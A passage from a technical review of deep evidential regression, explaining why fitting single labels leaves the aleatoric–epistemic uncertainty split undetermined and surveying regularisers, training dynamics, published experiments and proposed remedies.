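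μ given Σ ~ Gaussian(γ, Σ/ν).

The matrix Ψ corresponds to 2β and the count k to 2α. The aleatoric part is the matrix Ψ/(k − n − 1), and the epistemic part is that matrix divided by ν. With one outcome, both formulas reduce to those of the NIG. The predictive distribution is a multivariate Student-t. For three coordinates, the network needs 11 outputs: three for the centre, six for the symmetric matrix Ψ, and one each for the counts ν and k.

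Meinert and Lavin tried a version with the two counts tied together, and without the evidence regulariser, on 300 points scattered around a circle. The points became sparser towards the middle of the input range. Across 100 trained networks, the count dropped there, as it should, but not every network converged to this solution. With fewer points, the networks overfitted badly.

*Equivariant Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) uses the same distribution for the three components of the force on an atom. In *Trust It or Not* (2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues use it for systems that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from pairs of photographs, and compare it with separate NIGs for the three coordinates. The choice made almost no difference on indoor scenes similar to the training data. On a less familiar dataset, replacing the separate NIGs with the single distribution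 raised the rank correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.323 to 0.348. (A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put all cases in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) Their model took 81 milliseconds per pair of photographs, against 317 for an ensemble of five, but the ensemble was better on average at keeping the error low as they discarded uncertain points.

### Recent applications

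The method remains in wide use. *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery* (2026) applies the loss only at labelled pixels. *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) combines the four outputs with a newer regulariser. Speed is a large part of the method's appeal. The crystal-energy model of Su and colleagues took 3.8 milliseconds per structure, compared with 17.8 for an ensemble of five. Its total uncertainty also ranked the energy errors better than the ensemble's, with a correlation of 0.459 against 0.412.

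Several of these projects report how well each part of the variance ranks the errors.

| Application | Test data | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal energies, Su and colleagues | Held-out structures | 0.432 | 0.443 |
| Scene reconstruction, Zhu and colleagues | ETH3D | 0.309 | 0.348 |
| Point matching, Li and colleagues | MegaDepth | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Point matching, Li and colleagues | ScanNet | 0.25 | 0.84 |

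The epistemic part ranks the errors better in every row, though sometimes only slightly. Li and colleagues trained their model on outdoor photographs, and on ScanNet's indoor scenes only the epistemic part remained a good indicator of error. They discarded matches where either part was too large, which improved their results slightly.

These correlations don't show that the network separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty correctly. An error includes noise as well as a mistake about the mean, so a perfect aleatoric estimate would also correlate with it. The two estimates aren't separate measurements either, since the epistemic estimate is the aleatoric estimate divided by ν. A network could rank errors well even if its epistemic estimate were ten times too large.

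The ranking can also fail. Chodavarapu (2026), in *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression*, trained a network to date small patches of three medieval manuscripts, using the original loss with λ = 0.1. Its 90% intervals contained the labelled date for 92.6% of the test patches, compared with 79.7% for an ensemble, but were about eight times as wide as the ensemble's. The aleatoric part had a rank correlation of 0.729 with the error, while the quantity labelled epistemic had a correlation of −0.011. However, the paper's formula labels β/(ν(α − 1)) "total", although it is the epistemic part, and treats 1/ν as the epistemic factor. If the experiments follow that formula, the correlation for the true epistemic part is the 0.258 reported for the total.

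Chodavarapu attributes the near-zero figure to good coverage of all three scripts in training and expects epistemic uncertainty to rise sharply for an unfamiliar one. But the paper's discussion of limitations reports that on scripts absent from the training set, the predicted dates were wrong by more than 300 years and epistemic uncertainty did not spike.

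## Why fitting single labels does not identify the split

The likelihood term in deep evidential regression has the same value for a range of splits, from nearly all aleatoric to nearly all epistemic, so the labels can't determine which split is right. Poor training might explain why the manuscript-dating network missed by more than 300 years with no jump in epistemic uncertainty, but even perfect training on any number of manuscripts would not have guaranteed a better split.

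### The equal-likelihood curve

The NIG has four parameters, but the Student-t predictive has only three: the centre γ, the squared scale s² = β(1 + ν)/(να) and the degrees of freedom 2α. The parameters β and ν affect the predictive only through s².

The two-step draw shows why. For a given σ², the label has variance W = σ²(1 + ν)/ν around γ, as in the derivation of the Student-t. Multiplying an inverse-gamma variable such as σ² by a constant multiplies its scale by the same constant, so

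W ~ inverse-gamma(α, αs²)

y given W ~ Gaussian(γ, W).

These two lines describe the label completely, and ν appears in them only inside s². We can therefore choose any positive ν, set

β = s²αν/(1 + ν),

and leave the probability density of every possible label exactly as it was. With γ, α and s² held fixed, the NIGs that we get by varying ν form the equal-likelihood curve. All of them satisfy the limits that Amini and colleagues place on the parameters. No other NIG gives the same predictive distribution, because two Student-t distributions with different centres, scales or degrees of freedom are never the same.

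Write T for the total variance, s²α/(α − 1), which does not involve ν. Substituting β into the formulas for the two parts gives

aleatoric part: β/(α − 1) = T · ν/(1 + ν)

epistemic part: β/(ν(α − 1)) = T · 1/(1 + ν).

The epistemic share, 1/(1 + ν), can be any number between 0 and 1. The table shows points on one curve, where α = 3 and s² = 2, so T = 3. The last two columns show the likelihood term and the evidence regulariser (with λ = 0.01) for a label 2 away from the centre.

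| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Likelihood term | Regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5.94 | 2.97 | 0.03 | 2.31 | 4.02 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.31 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.31 | 0.10 |
| 1/9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.31 | 0.064 |
| 1/99 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 2.97 | 2.31 | 0.060 |

In the top row, the model is almost certain of the mean and treats the scatter as noise. In the bottom row, it predicts almost no noise, and the mean could lie nearly anywhere the label could. Each label is the sum of an unknown mean and a noise term, and we observe only the sum, just as a + b = 4 gives the total but not the values of a and b.

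More data of the same kind do not help. The likelihood of a dataset is a product with one factor per label, and moving along the curve changes none of the factors. This is true even if several labels share an input, because the loss scores each label separately, as if it had its own draw of μ. (Two labels known to share one draw would be correlated, and that correlation would carry the missing information.)

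The substitution also works at each input independently. We can replace a network's ν with any other positive function of the input, adjust β to match, and fit the training set equally well. A depth network could assign high epistemic uncertainty to the pedestrian and low to the shop window, or the reverse. A small network might not output exactly the β that a given ν requires, and the fits would then differ slightly. That difference would depend on which functions the network can represent and would not measure how much the network had learned about each input.

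Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) derived this result in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* by differentiating the log-likelihood with respect to ν along such a path and finding zero. They describe the Student-t as a projection of the NIG that does not determine all four NIG parameters. In their view, separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty at a point requires some smoothness across inputs and prior knowledge of at least one of the two. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025), a study of networks with built-in symmetries, also states that the split is not identifiable. Its statement that several parameter sets can fit "similar likelihoods" understates the problem, because the likelihoods along the path are equal.

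The curve also bends, so averaging two points on it that fit equally well usually gives a worse fit. Averaging the second and fourth rows of the table gives ν = 4.56 and β = 3, for which the total variance is 1.83 instead of 3. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) use pairs of points like these to prove that the loss is not convex. Anyone who combines several evidential networks should average their predictive distributions or variances, not the raw parameters.

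### Why the evidence regulariser does not help

The full loss adds the evidence regulariser, λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α). Along the curve, γ, α and the likelihood term are constant, so for any label y ≠ γ the regulariser and the full loss both decrease as ν falls towards 0, where the epistemic share is 100%.

As Meinert and colleagues point out, this happens whatever the data are, because the average miss only multiplies 2ν, so it can't change which ν is best. Any positive penalty strength λ leads to the same limit. The two corrections to the penalty discussed earlier don't change that limit either. Replacing 2ν + α by ν + 2α still leaves a term that increases with ν. Measuring the miss in units of the predicted spread, as Meinert and colleagues propose, divides the penalty by s, which is constant along the curve.

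If an input is surrounded by unlimited training data, the mean there is known, so all the remaining scatter is noise and ν should be infinite. The exact minimum of the loss is at the opposite extreme, so the split is as wrong as it could be where data are most plentiful.

The best values of γ, α and s² depend on the labels, so Meinert and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the loss is uninformative about the NIG parameters in general. But the loss can't determine ν, and without ν the total uncertainty can't be divided into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

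A trained network also does not reach this minimum. The softplus function never outputs exactly zero, so no finite weights give ν = 0, and people stop training long before the network gets close. The value of ν when training stops depends on the starting weights, the optimiser, λ and the number of steps. When Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic-curve experiment with 50 networks, they obtained finite values of ν, and the epistemic uncertainty was large outside the training range, as in the original plots. Their proof is consistent with those plots, but it means that the pattern comes from how training proceeded. The minimum of the loss therefore cannot justify the pattern, and training for longer is not a way to improve it.

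### Other losses and other penalties

Amini and colleagues average the candidate Gaussians into one predictive distribution and then score the label against it. Jürgens and colleagues call this inner loss minimisation. Several other evidential methods use an outer loss, which scores the label against each candidate Gaussian separately and then averages the scores. For the NIG, the outer loss for one label is

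½ [ (α/β)(y − γ)² + 1/ν + log β − ψ(α) + log 2π ],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ.

Here ν occurs in a single term, 1/ν, so the outer loss does have a preference. Raising ν from 1 to 9 lowers the loss by 0.44 for every label, and the minimum is at infinite ν, with no epistemic uncertainty at all. The count α also goes to infinity. To see this, write v for β/α. Then log β − ψ(α) equals log v plus the quantity log α − ψ(α), which is always positive and shrinks to zero as α grows. What remains in the limit is

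½ log v + (y − γ)²/(2v) + constant,

which is the loss of Nix and Weigend's mean-and-variance network. The two extra outputs have dropped out.

Jürgens and colleagues prove a general form of this collapse for classification and count data as well as regression. They assume that the underlying loss is convex in the predicted distribution, that the network can approximate any second-order distribution, and that there is no penalty. Under these conditions, complete certainty about a single outcome distribution at every training input is always among the minimisers. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss is never smaller than the loss of the average, so spreading belief over several candidate distributions cannot lower the loss. This holds for any number of training examples.

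To prevent the collapse, many methods add a penalty that pulls the second-order distribution towards a vague one, often by rewarding high entropy. With a reward of λ times the entropy of the NIG, the terms of the outer loss that contain ν become

1/(2ν) + (λ/2) log ν,

and the minimum is at ν = 1/λ. If λ = 0.01, the virtual count is 100 at every input, however many examples the training set contains.

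The same reward also singles out one point on the equal-likelihood curve of the inner loss. Along the curve, the entropy of the NIG is

log ν − (3/2) log(1 + ν) + constant,

which has its peak at ν = 2. The epistemic share is then exactly one third at every input, for every dataset and every positive λ. Even this number depends on an arbitrary convention. If we compute the entropy over the mean and the standard deviation σ, instead of the mean and the variance σ², the peak moves to ν = 1 and the share becomes one half. The two versions describe the same set of Gaussians.

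| Loss | Best ν | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|
| Inner, no penalty | Any | Anything between 0 and 1 |
| Inner, evidence regulariser | Towards 0 | Towards 1 |
| Inner, entropy over μ and σ² | 2 | 1/3 |
| Inner, entropy over μ and σ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Outer, no penalty | Towards infinity | Towards 0 |
| Outer, entropy over μ and σ², λ = 0.01 | 100 | 1/101 |

No row of this table depends on the labels. A penalty can make the split unique, but the choice of penalty then determines the split.

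### Uncertainty budgets and fixed targets

Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for judging whether a split is right. It is the distribution of predictions for one input from many ordinary networks, each trained on a fresh training set of the same size. Its spread shows how much the prediction depends on which training data were drawn, and it normally shrinks as the training sets get larger. An evidential network should ideally output this distribution from a single training set.

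Their theorem about penalties covers those based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a fixed vague distribution, added to either an inner or an outer loss. For any source of data, it guarantees only that the network's second-order distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input. It does not rule out that a well-chosen λ could match the reference. The evidence regulariser is not a penalty of this kind, so the theorem does not apply to the original method.

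The proof uses the fact that minimising a loss plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone under a limit on the penalty, with λ setting the limit. Jürgens and colleagues describe this limit as an uncertainty budget for the training set, but it is really a minimum, because the network must keep enough spread to stay within a set distance of a vague distribution. An outer loss is lowest when there is no spread, so the network keeps only as much as the limit requires. The correct amount depends on the size of the training set, but λ stays fixed at the value the user chose.

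Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found the exact minimum for a wide class of outer losses with a penalty of this type. Let θ stand for the parameters of a candidate distribution (μ and σ² for a Gaussian), and let p(θ) be the vague distribution. The best second-order distribution at an input is then proportional to

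p(θ) · exp( (1/λ) · E[log p(y | θ)] ),

where the average runs over the labels that can occur at that input. This is the Bayesian posterior that we would reach after seeing 1/λ perfectly typical labels. A real posterior would have the actual number of labels in place of 1/λ. The formula also explains the virtual count of 1/λ in the regression example, where p(θ) was flat.

In classification, the candidates are lists of class probabilities, and the usual second-order distribution is the Dirichlet, which has one count per class. Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, λ = 0.01, and the vague distribution has a count of 1 for each class. The network's target is then a Dirichlet with counts 71 and 31. This target stays the same as the data grow, so the epistemic uncertainty never vanishes. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ, although the noise in the labels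 does not.

This result assumes unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the target, and training that reaches the global minimum. It covers several well-known classification methods and two regression methods with outer losses. Shen and colleagues state that it does not cover the loss of Amini and colleagues. For deep evidential regression, the argument against the split is based on the equal-likelihood curve and how the evidence regulariser behaves along it.

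### Classes, counts and a split that is unique but wrong

The Dirichlet, another second-order distribution, has the same problem as the NIG. A Dirichlet with counts 7 and 3 predicts the two classes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and so does one with counts 700 and 300. An inner loss without a penalty is the same for both, although the second represents a hundred times as much evidence. Jürgens and colleagues prove that the solution is not unique for either family.

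Fitting single labels does identify the split in one model for count data. The outcome follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the second-order distribution over the unknown mean is a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b. The predictive distribution is then a negative binomial, whose two parameters determine a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b + a/b². The epistemic part is a/b², the variance of the unknown Poisson mean.

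Suppose a network predicts how many cyclists pass a counter in a minute, and at some input the counts average 4 with a variance of 6. The fit gives a = 8 and b = 2, so the epistemic part is 2. With unlimited data, nothing is left to learn about how the count depends on the input, so the extra variance has another cause, such as weather that the input does not include. If the counts were Poisson, the fitted epistemic part would go to zero. In both cases, the epistemic part measures how much more the counts vary than a Poisson distribution allows. Jürgens and colleagues call the epistemic estimate arbitrary here too, because training selects the gamma distribution that gives the best negative binomial fit.

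A quantity can therefore be identified and still not mean what its name suggests. For example, the labels determine the NIG parameter α through the heaviness of the tails. In the conjugate model, heavy tails represent uncertainty about σ². But if the noise itself has heavy tails, α stays small even when we know the noise distribution exactly.

### Whether any loss could work

The failures so far involve particular losses, so a different loss might avoid them. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, used the theory of scoring rules to investigate whether any loss is strictly proper for second-order distributions. A loss is proper if reporting an honest belief minimizes the forecaster's expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The logarithmic loss is strictly proper for ordinary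 probability forecasts, which is why it can train a network to output them.

No loss computed from one label at a time can be strictly proper for second-order distributions. Suppose a forecaster believes the second-order distribution Q and reports R. To find the expected loss, we draw an outcome distribution from Q, draw a label from that, and average the loss of R on the label. A label drawn this way follows the predictive distribution of Q. Two forecasters whose beliefs lie on the same equal-likelihood curve share a predictive distribution, so they expect the same loss from every possible report. A strictly proper loss would make each forecaster's own belief their only best report, which is impossible here because the two have the same best reports but different beliefs.

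Bengs and colleagues aimed to show the stronger result that such losses are not even proper. This needs extra conditions, because a loss that ignores the report is trivially proper. For regression, they exclude losses that rank reports only by the distance between the predicted mean and the label, and losses under which some other report scores better than one that is fully certain of the correct outcome distribution. These conditions don't cover every loss, and the paper's main claim is only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

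Amini and colleagues' loss falls under the condition about certainty. A forecaster who knows the outcome's Gaussian distribution exactly should report an infinite ν. The evidence regulariser makes the loss for that report infinite unless the label is exactly at the centre, whereas the loss for a report with ν = 1 is finite. The regulariser causes this problem, because the likelihood term alone is proper. The true predictive distribution has the lowest expected logarithmic loss, and an honest report produces that distribution, as do all the other reports on the curve.

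Shen and colleagues object that the negative result is limited because it does not cover distillation, in which a single network learns to reproduce a second-order distribution already obtained another way, for example from an ensemble. The loss then compares two second-order distributions directly, so the argument about single labels does not apply. This is correct, but distillation relies on the ensemble for information that the labels lack, so it doesn't help a method that has only labels to learn from.

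They also found errors in an earlier paper by Bengs's group, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), which dealt with classification. That paper required epistemic uncertainty to fall as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. One of its theorems, which still holds, showed that an outer loss without a penalty leads to certainty. The proofs of two others, on penalties that are too strong or too weak, set the entropy of a point mass to zero, when it is minus infinity. After the correction, the theorem about weak penalties no longer holds, but the conclusion about strong ones does, because the fixed target of Shen and colleagues implies it for every positive λ.

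Researchers agree less about what the right answer would be. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty is "necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior". They reason that a label can test a predicted outcome distribution, but testing a second-order distribution would require observing outcome distributions, and each input has only one. Yet all three also wrote the later paper with Jürgens, whose reference distribution needs no prior, only the ability to imagine repeating the training on fresh data. Meinert and colleagues doubt that epistemic uncertainty has a true value at all. The equal-likelihood curve is a problem on any of these views, because every point on it fits the labels equally well, whichever one is correct.

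### What the labels do identify

With enough labels near an input, the likelihood term determines γ, s² and α, and therefore the predictive distribution, including its total variance and every prediction interval. All five rows of the first table have a total variance of 3 and a 95% interval of γ ± 3.46. They also have the same negative log-likelihood, interval coverage and predictive entropy on any dataset, so tests based on these quantities can't detect a wrong split.

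The estimate of total variance relies on the assumption that the outcome follows a Student-t distribution. If it doesn't, the likelihood term selects the closest Student-t, whose variance can differ from that of the outcome. A mean-and-variance network avoids this error because its best variance is the average squared error, whatever the distribution of the outcome. The evidence regulariser introduces a further error because it contains α as well as ν, and α affects the predictive distribution. The penalty pulls α down and makes the tails heavier than the labels alone would, so in the full loss even the total variance depends partly on λ.

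## What trained evidential networks measure in practice

Trained evidential networks often report high epistemic uncertainty away from their training data, even though the labels do not determine ν and the evidence regulariser favours ν = 0 everywhere. Meinert and colleagues studied the training process to explain this. They concluded that the reported uncertainty tracks how quickly the network learned to fit each region, so its size has no standard Bayesian or frequentist meaning.

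### One training run

Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic-curve experiment with 1,000 inputs spread uniformly between −4 and 4. Each label was x³ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained a small network 50 times from different random starting weights, each time for 500 epochs (passes through the data) with λ = 0.01.

An untrained network typically predicts values near zero everywhere. Labels at x = 4 average 64, so the initial errors there are about 64, while the initial errors at x = 1 average about 2.5 and are mostly noise. The gradient of the evidence regulariser with respect to ν is 2λ|y − γ|, so the regulariser initially pushes ν down about 25 times as hard at x = 4 as at x = 1. This push weakens as the predictions improve, but in the experiments the errors in the first epochs largely determined how small ν eventually became.

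If nothing counteracted the penalty, ν would drop almost to zero at once. Meinert and colleagues found that when the same kind of penalty is combined with a likelihood that does not contain ν, the optimiser drives ν to zero within the computer's precision, even if λ is very small.

Deep evidential regression avoids this because ν also affects the width of the Student-t, s = √(β(1 + ν)/(να)). For a single label, the likelihood term is lowest when s equals the absolute prediction error. Early in training the errors exceed the width, so lowering ν reduces both terms of the loss. The width soon becomes too large, and lowering ν further then increases the likelihood term. This increase is steep when ν is small, since halving ν from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly doubles s² unless α or β also changes.

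Once the width is close to 3, ν can keep falling only if β falls with it. The network then moves along the equal-likelihood curve, which Meinert and colleagues call a valley in the loss. Progress is slow, partly because the misses are now small and partly because the valley curves while an optimiser takes straight steps, so it keeps leaving the valley and cannot build up much momentum. Meinert and Lavin noted earlier that the minimum at ν = 0 is numerically unstable, so optimisers fail to converge to it. But ν is still pushed down, because with this much noise the average miss is 2.4 even when γ is exactly right. Where ν ends up therefore depends on when training ends.

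The speed of fitting carries some information about the amount of data, because a region with many examples contributes more to each epoch and the network tends to fit it sooner. Meinert and colleagues suggest that future methods might exploit this. However, speed also depends on the shape of the curve and on the network's first predictions. The cubic data are as dense near x = 4 as near x = 1, yet training pushes ν much harder near x = 4 because the labels there are far from zero.

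There are no labels beyond x = 4, so the outputs there depend on how the trained network extrapolates. Because ν is low and the width is growing at the edge of the data, epistemic uncertainty will probably be high beyond it, but the loss does not require this.

### The reported noise was too small

The true noise had a standard deviation of 3 at every input. The networks' aleatoric standard deviation, √(β/(α − 1)), varied with x and peaked at roughly 0.7, but the width s was close to 3 throughout the training range. The networks had learned the scatter of the labels quite well, but the NIG formulas attributed almost none of it to noise.

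By a rough calculation, about 97% of the total variance counts as epistemic, even in the middle of the training data. Within the training range, α settled near 2. With α = 2 and s = 3, the total variance is 9 × 2/(2 − 1) = 18. An aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7 gives a variance of 0.49, less than 3% of that total.

The total of 18 is twice the true variance of 9 because α = 2 implies heavy tails, whereas Gaussian noise corresponds to a very large α. The evidence regulariser lowers α directly. The labels also provide little information about α, because most fall near the centre of the distribution and only the rare ones in the tails indicate how heavy they are. Meinert and Lavin drew samples from Student-t distributions with known parameters and made 200 fits at each sample size. With small samples, the estimates of both the width and the degrees of freedom were biased.

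The width also accounts for much of the apparent epistemic uncertainty. Rearranging the NIG formulas gives

epistemic standard deviation: √Var[μ] = s · √(α / ((α − 1)(1 + ν))).

If ν is small everywhere and α varies little, the epistemic estimate is a multiple of s. When Meinert and colleagues plotted s separately, it showed most of the features that had seemed characteristic of the epistemic estimate.

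### The depth networks

Depth estimation was the strongest evidence for the original method, so Meinert and colleagues reran it using Amini and colleagues' code and indoor photographs. They compared three uncertainty scores from the same outputs: the original epistemic standard deviation, the width s, and 1/√ν. For each score, they discarded the most uncertain pixels, measured how the error fell, and checked interval coverage. The epistemic score and the width gave nearly the same results, while 1/√ν was less useful.

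A plain mean-and-variance network has no output for epistemic uncertainty, yet its predicted standard deviation also separated the familiar indoor scenes from outdoor driving scenes. After 26,000 training iterations, this standard deviation was well calibrated. After 45,000, it was less well calibrated but separated the two kinds of scene better. An evidential network's ability to recognise unfamiliar photographs is therefore no evidence that it has isolated epistemic uncertainty, since a network with no output for epistemic uncertainty can do the same.

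Meinert and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation. In their other experiments, the width became far larger than the noise wherever the network fitted badly. If the noise is small throughout a dataset, a large width mostly indicates a poor fit. This agrees with Nix and Weigend's result that a variance output includes the squared error of the predicted mean as well as the noise.

### Other readings of the same outputs

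In view of these results, Meinert and colleagues propose to read the four outputs differently.

| Quantity | Original reading | Proposed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | √(β/(α − 1)) | s = √(β(1 + ν)/(να)) |
| Ignorance | √(β/(ν(α − 1))) | 1/√ν |

On the cubic curve, the new noise estimate is about 3 rather than at most 0.7, which is a clear improvement. It is also constant along the equal-likelihood curve, so the labels determine it. But s measures all the scatter around the prediction, which equals the noise only where the network fits the mean well.

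The measure of epistemic uncertainty is weaker. It is the original epistemic standard deviation divided by the original aleatoric one, so it depends only on ν, the one parameter that the labels don't determine. It also has no units, so the user of a depth network can't tell from a value of 0.5 how many metres the mean might be off.

Noise can also distort this reading. In another experiment, the true curve was flat except for a very narrow pulse, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the left and 0.1 to the right. The network fitted the pulse badly, so estimated epistemic uncertainty should have peaked there and fallen off equally on both sides, but with the original regulariser it was asymmetric. The regulariser pushes ν down in proportion to the noise, so the push was about ten times as strong on the noisier side. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior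 Risk* (2026) also derives this dependence on noise. The asymmetry disappeared with a modified loss that measures each error relative to the predicted spread.

*DeepUQ* (Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord, 2024) tested the width against known noise in twelve experiments. These covered two kinds of data (straight lines and simulated galaxy images), with Gaussian noise added to either the inputs or the outcomes at three levels. The width always increased with the true noise, but it met the paper's standard for calibration in only two experiments, compared with seven for an ensemble of ten mean-and-variance networks. The width was mostly too large at the lowest noise level and too small at the other two.

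Their standard required the true value to lie within one standard deviation of the network's estimates, so a network whose estimates barely vary can fail because of a small bias. The Student-t's heavy tails may explain some of the underestimates. If α is fixed at 2, the Student-t that best fits Gaussian noise has a width of only 83% of the true standard deviation.

Meinert and colleagues call their results negative because their new readings help to interpret the outputs but cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, as the original method was meant to do. Their own use of the width shows the difficulty. They introduce it as a measure of noise, but after the depth experiment they describe it as a reasonable practical proxy for epistemic uncertainty.

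### When a ranking may be enough

Some tasks need only the order of the uncertainties. Meinert and colleagues argue that if a large uncertainty only sends a case to a human supervisor, its exact size matters less, and a fast heuristic that needs no unfamiliar examples in training is still highly valuable. Jürgens and colleagues make a similar point about detecting unfamiliar inputs, which they think probably explains why evidential methods have done well at that task. They suggest that the scores may roughly estimate how common an input's features were in training, but say that this needs more research.

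Some recent papers treat evidential learning as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which concerns how people click on ranked results, for example, combines an entropy reward with early stopping to keep the second-order distribution from collapsing to a point.

Whether a ranking is good enough depends on how it is used. Suppose a depth network ranks the shop window above the pedestrian because noise has lowered the window's ν. This does little harm if a person is using the ranking to check distances that may be wrong, since both error bars are wide. But someone using it to choose which scenes to photograph for further training would spend effort on windows, where more examples barely help.

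The ranking of inputs by epistemic uncertainty is also not guaranteed to be correct. If every estimate were wrong by the same factor, the order would be unchanged, but the labels leave ν undetermined at each input separately, so the factor can differ between inputs. In the manuscript-dating network, a regression model, epistemic uncertainty failed to rise on unfamiliar inputs.

Evidence from classification is also discouraging, though it concerns different losses. *probly* (2026) compared how well methods detect unfamiliar images by their epistemic uncertainty, using the ImageNet image collection, and two evidential classifiers were among the worst. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) varied the amount of training data from another image collection, CIFAR-100. An evidential classifier's epistemic uncertainty sometimes rose as the data increased, and its training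 was unstable.

### Reproducing a split

The split depends on the path of training, so two people can get different splits from the same data and loss, and a different random seed may be enough to cause this. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points from the cubic curve, changing only the starting weights, and got highly variable results. They used an entropy penalty instead of the evidence regulariser, so their experiment doesn't show how large the variation would be with the original loss. Meinert and colleagues used the original loss and plotted the first nine of their 50 networks. These nine also varied somewhat, though they reproduced the expected rise outside the training range.

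The learning rate and the stopping time determine how far the network travels along the valley. For the cubic curve, Amini and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005, ten times the rate Meinert and colleagues used. For depth estimation, they trained for 60,000 iterations and kept the version with the lowest error on validation images. This is a sensible way to choose γ, but it does not take ν into account, so ν is left at whatever value it had reached by then.

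The penalty strength λ can also change the uncertainties while barely changing the predictions. *Trustworthy Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction via Reliability-Aware Multi-Engine Fusion* (2026) gives averages over 20 seeds for a model that predicts how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins.

| λ | Mean absolute error | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
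| 0.001 | 0.824 | 0.014 | 1.463 |
| 0.005 | 0.816 | 0.027 | 1.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.814 | 0.042 | 1.491 |
| 0.05 | 0.823 | 0.078 | 1.596 |

The calibration error grew more than fivefold, while the mean absolute error changed by about 1%, less than its variation between seeds. Someone tuning λ for accuracy would choose 0.01, which has three times the calibration error of the smallest setting. None of these columns measures the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so they can't show which λ gives the right split. In particle physics, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the regularised version significantly worse than one that drops the penalty and ties ν to α.

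A published epistemic estimate should therefore come with its seed, optimiser, learning rate, λ, label scaling and stopping rule. It should also include the spread of ν at fixed inputs over several training runs, because an average over the test set can hide large changes at single inputs. A threshold such as "refuse if the epistemic standard deviation exceeds 2 metres" applies only to the trained network it was set for, so users need to check it again after every retraining, even if the accuracy has not changed.

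Even if runs agreed closely, their split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could be wrong. In classification experiments by Jürgens and colleagues, an entropy penalty made the runs agree much better, but the resulting distributions still differed substantially from the reference distribution obtained by retraining on fresh data.

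## Constraints that pick out one split

Fitting one label per input does not determine the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a method that reports a split has to get it from something other than the fit. A remedy has to make the split unique and ensure that the epistemic part reflects how little the model knows about that input. Several published remedies only make the split unique.

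In Bayesian regression on a network's last layer, the constraint comes from weights that all inputs share. The remedies below instead change the penalty, the labels or the source of the virtual count.

### Changed penalties and tied counts

The cheapest remedies alter the loss and need no extra data. Dividing each miss by the predicted spread, as Meinert and colleagues propose, still leaves ν = 0 as the best value. They also tried a version that replaces the Student-t with a Gaussian of variance σ̂² = β/ν. Its loss for one label is

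log σ̂² + (1 + λν)(y − γ)²/σ̂².

If the mean squared error is r², the best variance is (1 + λν)r², and the loss is then log r² + log(1 + λν) + 1. This too is lowest at ν = 0. While ν is above zero, minimising the loss also makes the noise variance too large by a factor of 1 + λν. With λ = 2, their setting for the cubic curve, a count of ν = 1 would triple the noise variance.

The pulse experiment used this Gaussian version. Its epistemic estimate became symmetric despite unequal noise on the two sides, but the comparison changed the likelihood, squared the error and normalised it, all at the same time, so it can't show how much the normalisation contributed. On the cubic curve, where the noise is the same everywhere, normalising the original penalty made no significant difference, and the Gaussian version varied much more between training runs. Meinert and colleagues suggest that the extra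 parameter α had been slowing and steadying the optimiser.

Tying the counts together makes the split unique. A network could output a single count n and set ν = 2α = n, as in a conjugate update that starts from equal counts. The heaviness of the labels' tails determines α, and the tie then determines ν. But the split depends on which tie is chosen. On the earlier curve with α = 3 and a total variance of 3, the tie ν = 2α gives an epistemic variance of 0.43, while ν = α gives 0.75.

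The tie ν = 2α sets the epistemic share of the variance from the tails of the fitted distribution, so the share doesn't measure ignorance. If the noise follows a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the fit gives α = 2, and the tie assigns a fifth of the variance to epistemic uncertainty however much data there is. With Gaussian noise and unlimited data, the share would correctly fall to zero, but only because Gaussian tails are light. The evidence regulariser can also hold α near 2 when the noise is Gaussian, as it did on the cubic curve, and the tie would then count the artificially heavy tails as epistemic uncertainty.

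Some changes to the loss aim at accuracy instead. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Evidence Contraction Issue in Deep Evidential Regression*, start from the observation that the method often predicts less accurately than a standard network. The gradient of the likelihood term with respect to the prediction γ is

−(2α + 1)ν(y − γ) / (ν(y − γ)² + 2β(1 + ν)).

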